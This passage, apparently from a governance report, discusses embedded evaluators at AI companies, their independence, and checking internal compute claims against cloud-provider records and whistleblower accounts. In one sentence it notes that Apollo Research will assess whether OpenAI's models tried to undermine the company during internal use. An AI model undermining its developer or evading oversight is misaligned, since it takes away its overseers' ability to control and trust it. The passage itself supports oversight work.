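OpenAI has made a narrower arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months to assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine the company during internal use. METR will start with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls short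 of the promise by OpenAI's chief executive to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Provider records could sometimes supply the independent evidence. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a cluster had switched to an unreleased model in March, a provider could at least confirm that the cluster existed and was busy that month.

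Evaluators are especially valuable at companies that run their own data centres. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Google and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning.

#### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few people,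 and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. The concern about social ties matters less for findings that leave little to interpret. A friendly evaluator might interpret ambiguous evidence generously, but could do little of that with a count of accelerator-hours that also has to match the records of five cloud companies.

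Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, so talk of "auditing" them is premature. Evaluators therefore have good reason to begin with the few internal claims that can be definitively checked, such as how many accelerators staff used and on which dates.

#### Whistleblowers

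An employee may know that a manager told staff to label internal jobs as customer service, or to run a model from a customer account to keep it out of the internal total. A provider would have no record of the instruction, and embedded evaluators might never hear of it. This is a good reason to interview and protect whistleblowers, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

Few employees know how the company uses all its computing, though. An engineer might be certain that one cluster ran an unreleased model in March but not know whether that was 1% or 10% of the total. An employee could also be mistaken or hold a grudge.

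Provider records are useful for checking a whistleblower's account because such accounts are usually specific. Suppose an engineer alleges that on 3 March the company moved 20,000 accelerators from serving customers to internal research without relabelling them. The provider could check whether a cluster of that size existed and whether its outgoing traffic fell sharply that day. If the traffic did not change, the checker should ask the engineer whether the cluster's answers still passed through the same gateway before rejecting the allegation. If the traffic fell sharply within an hour, the checker would have good reason to ask the developer for that cluster's job logs.
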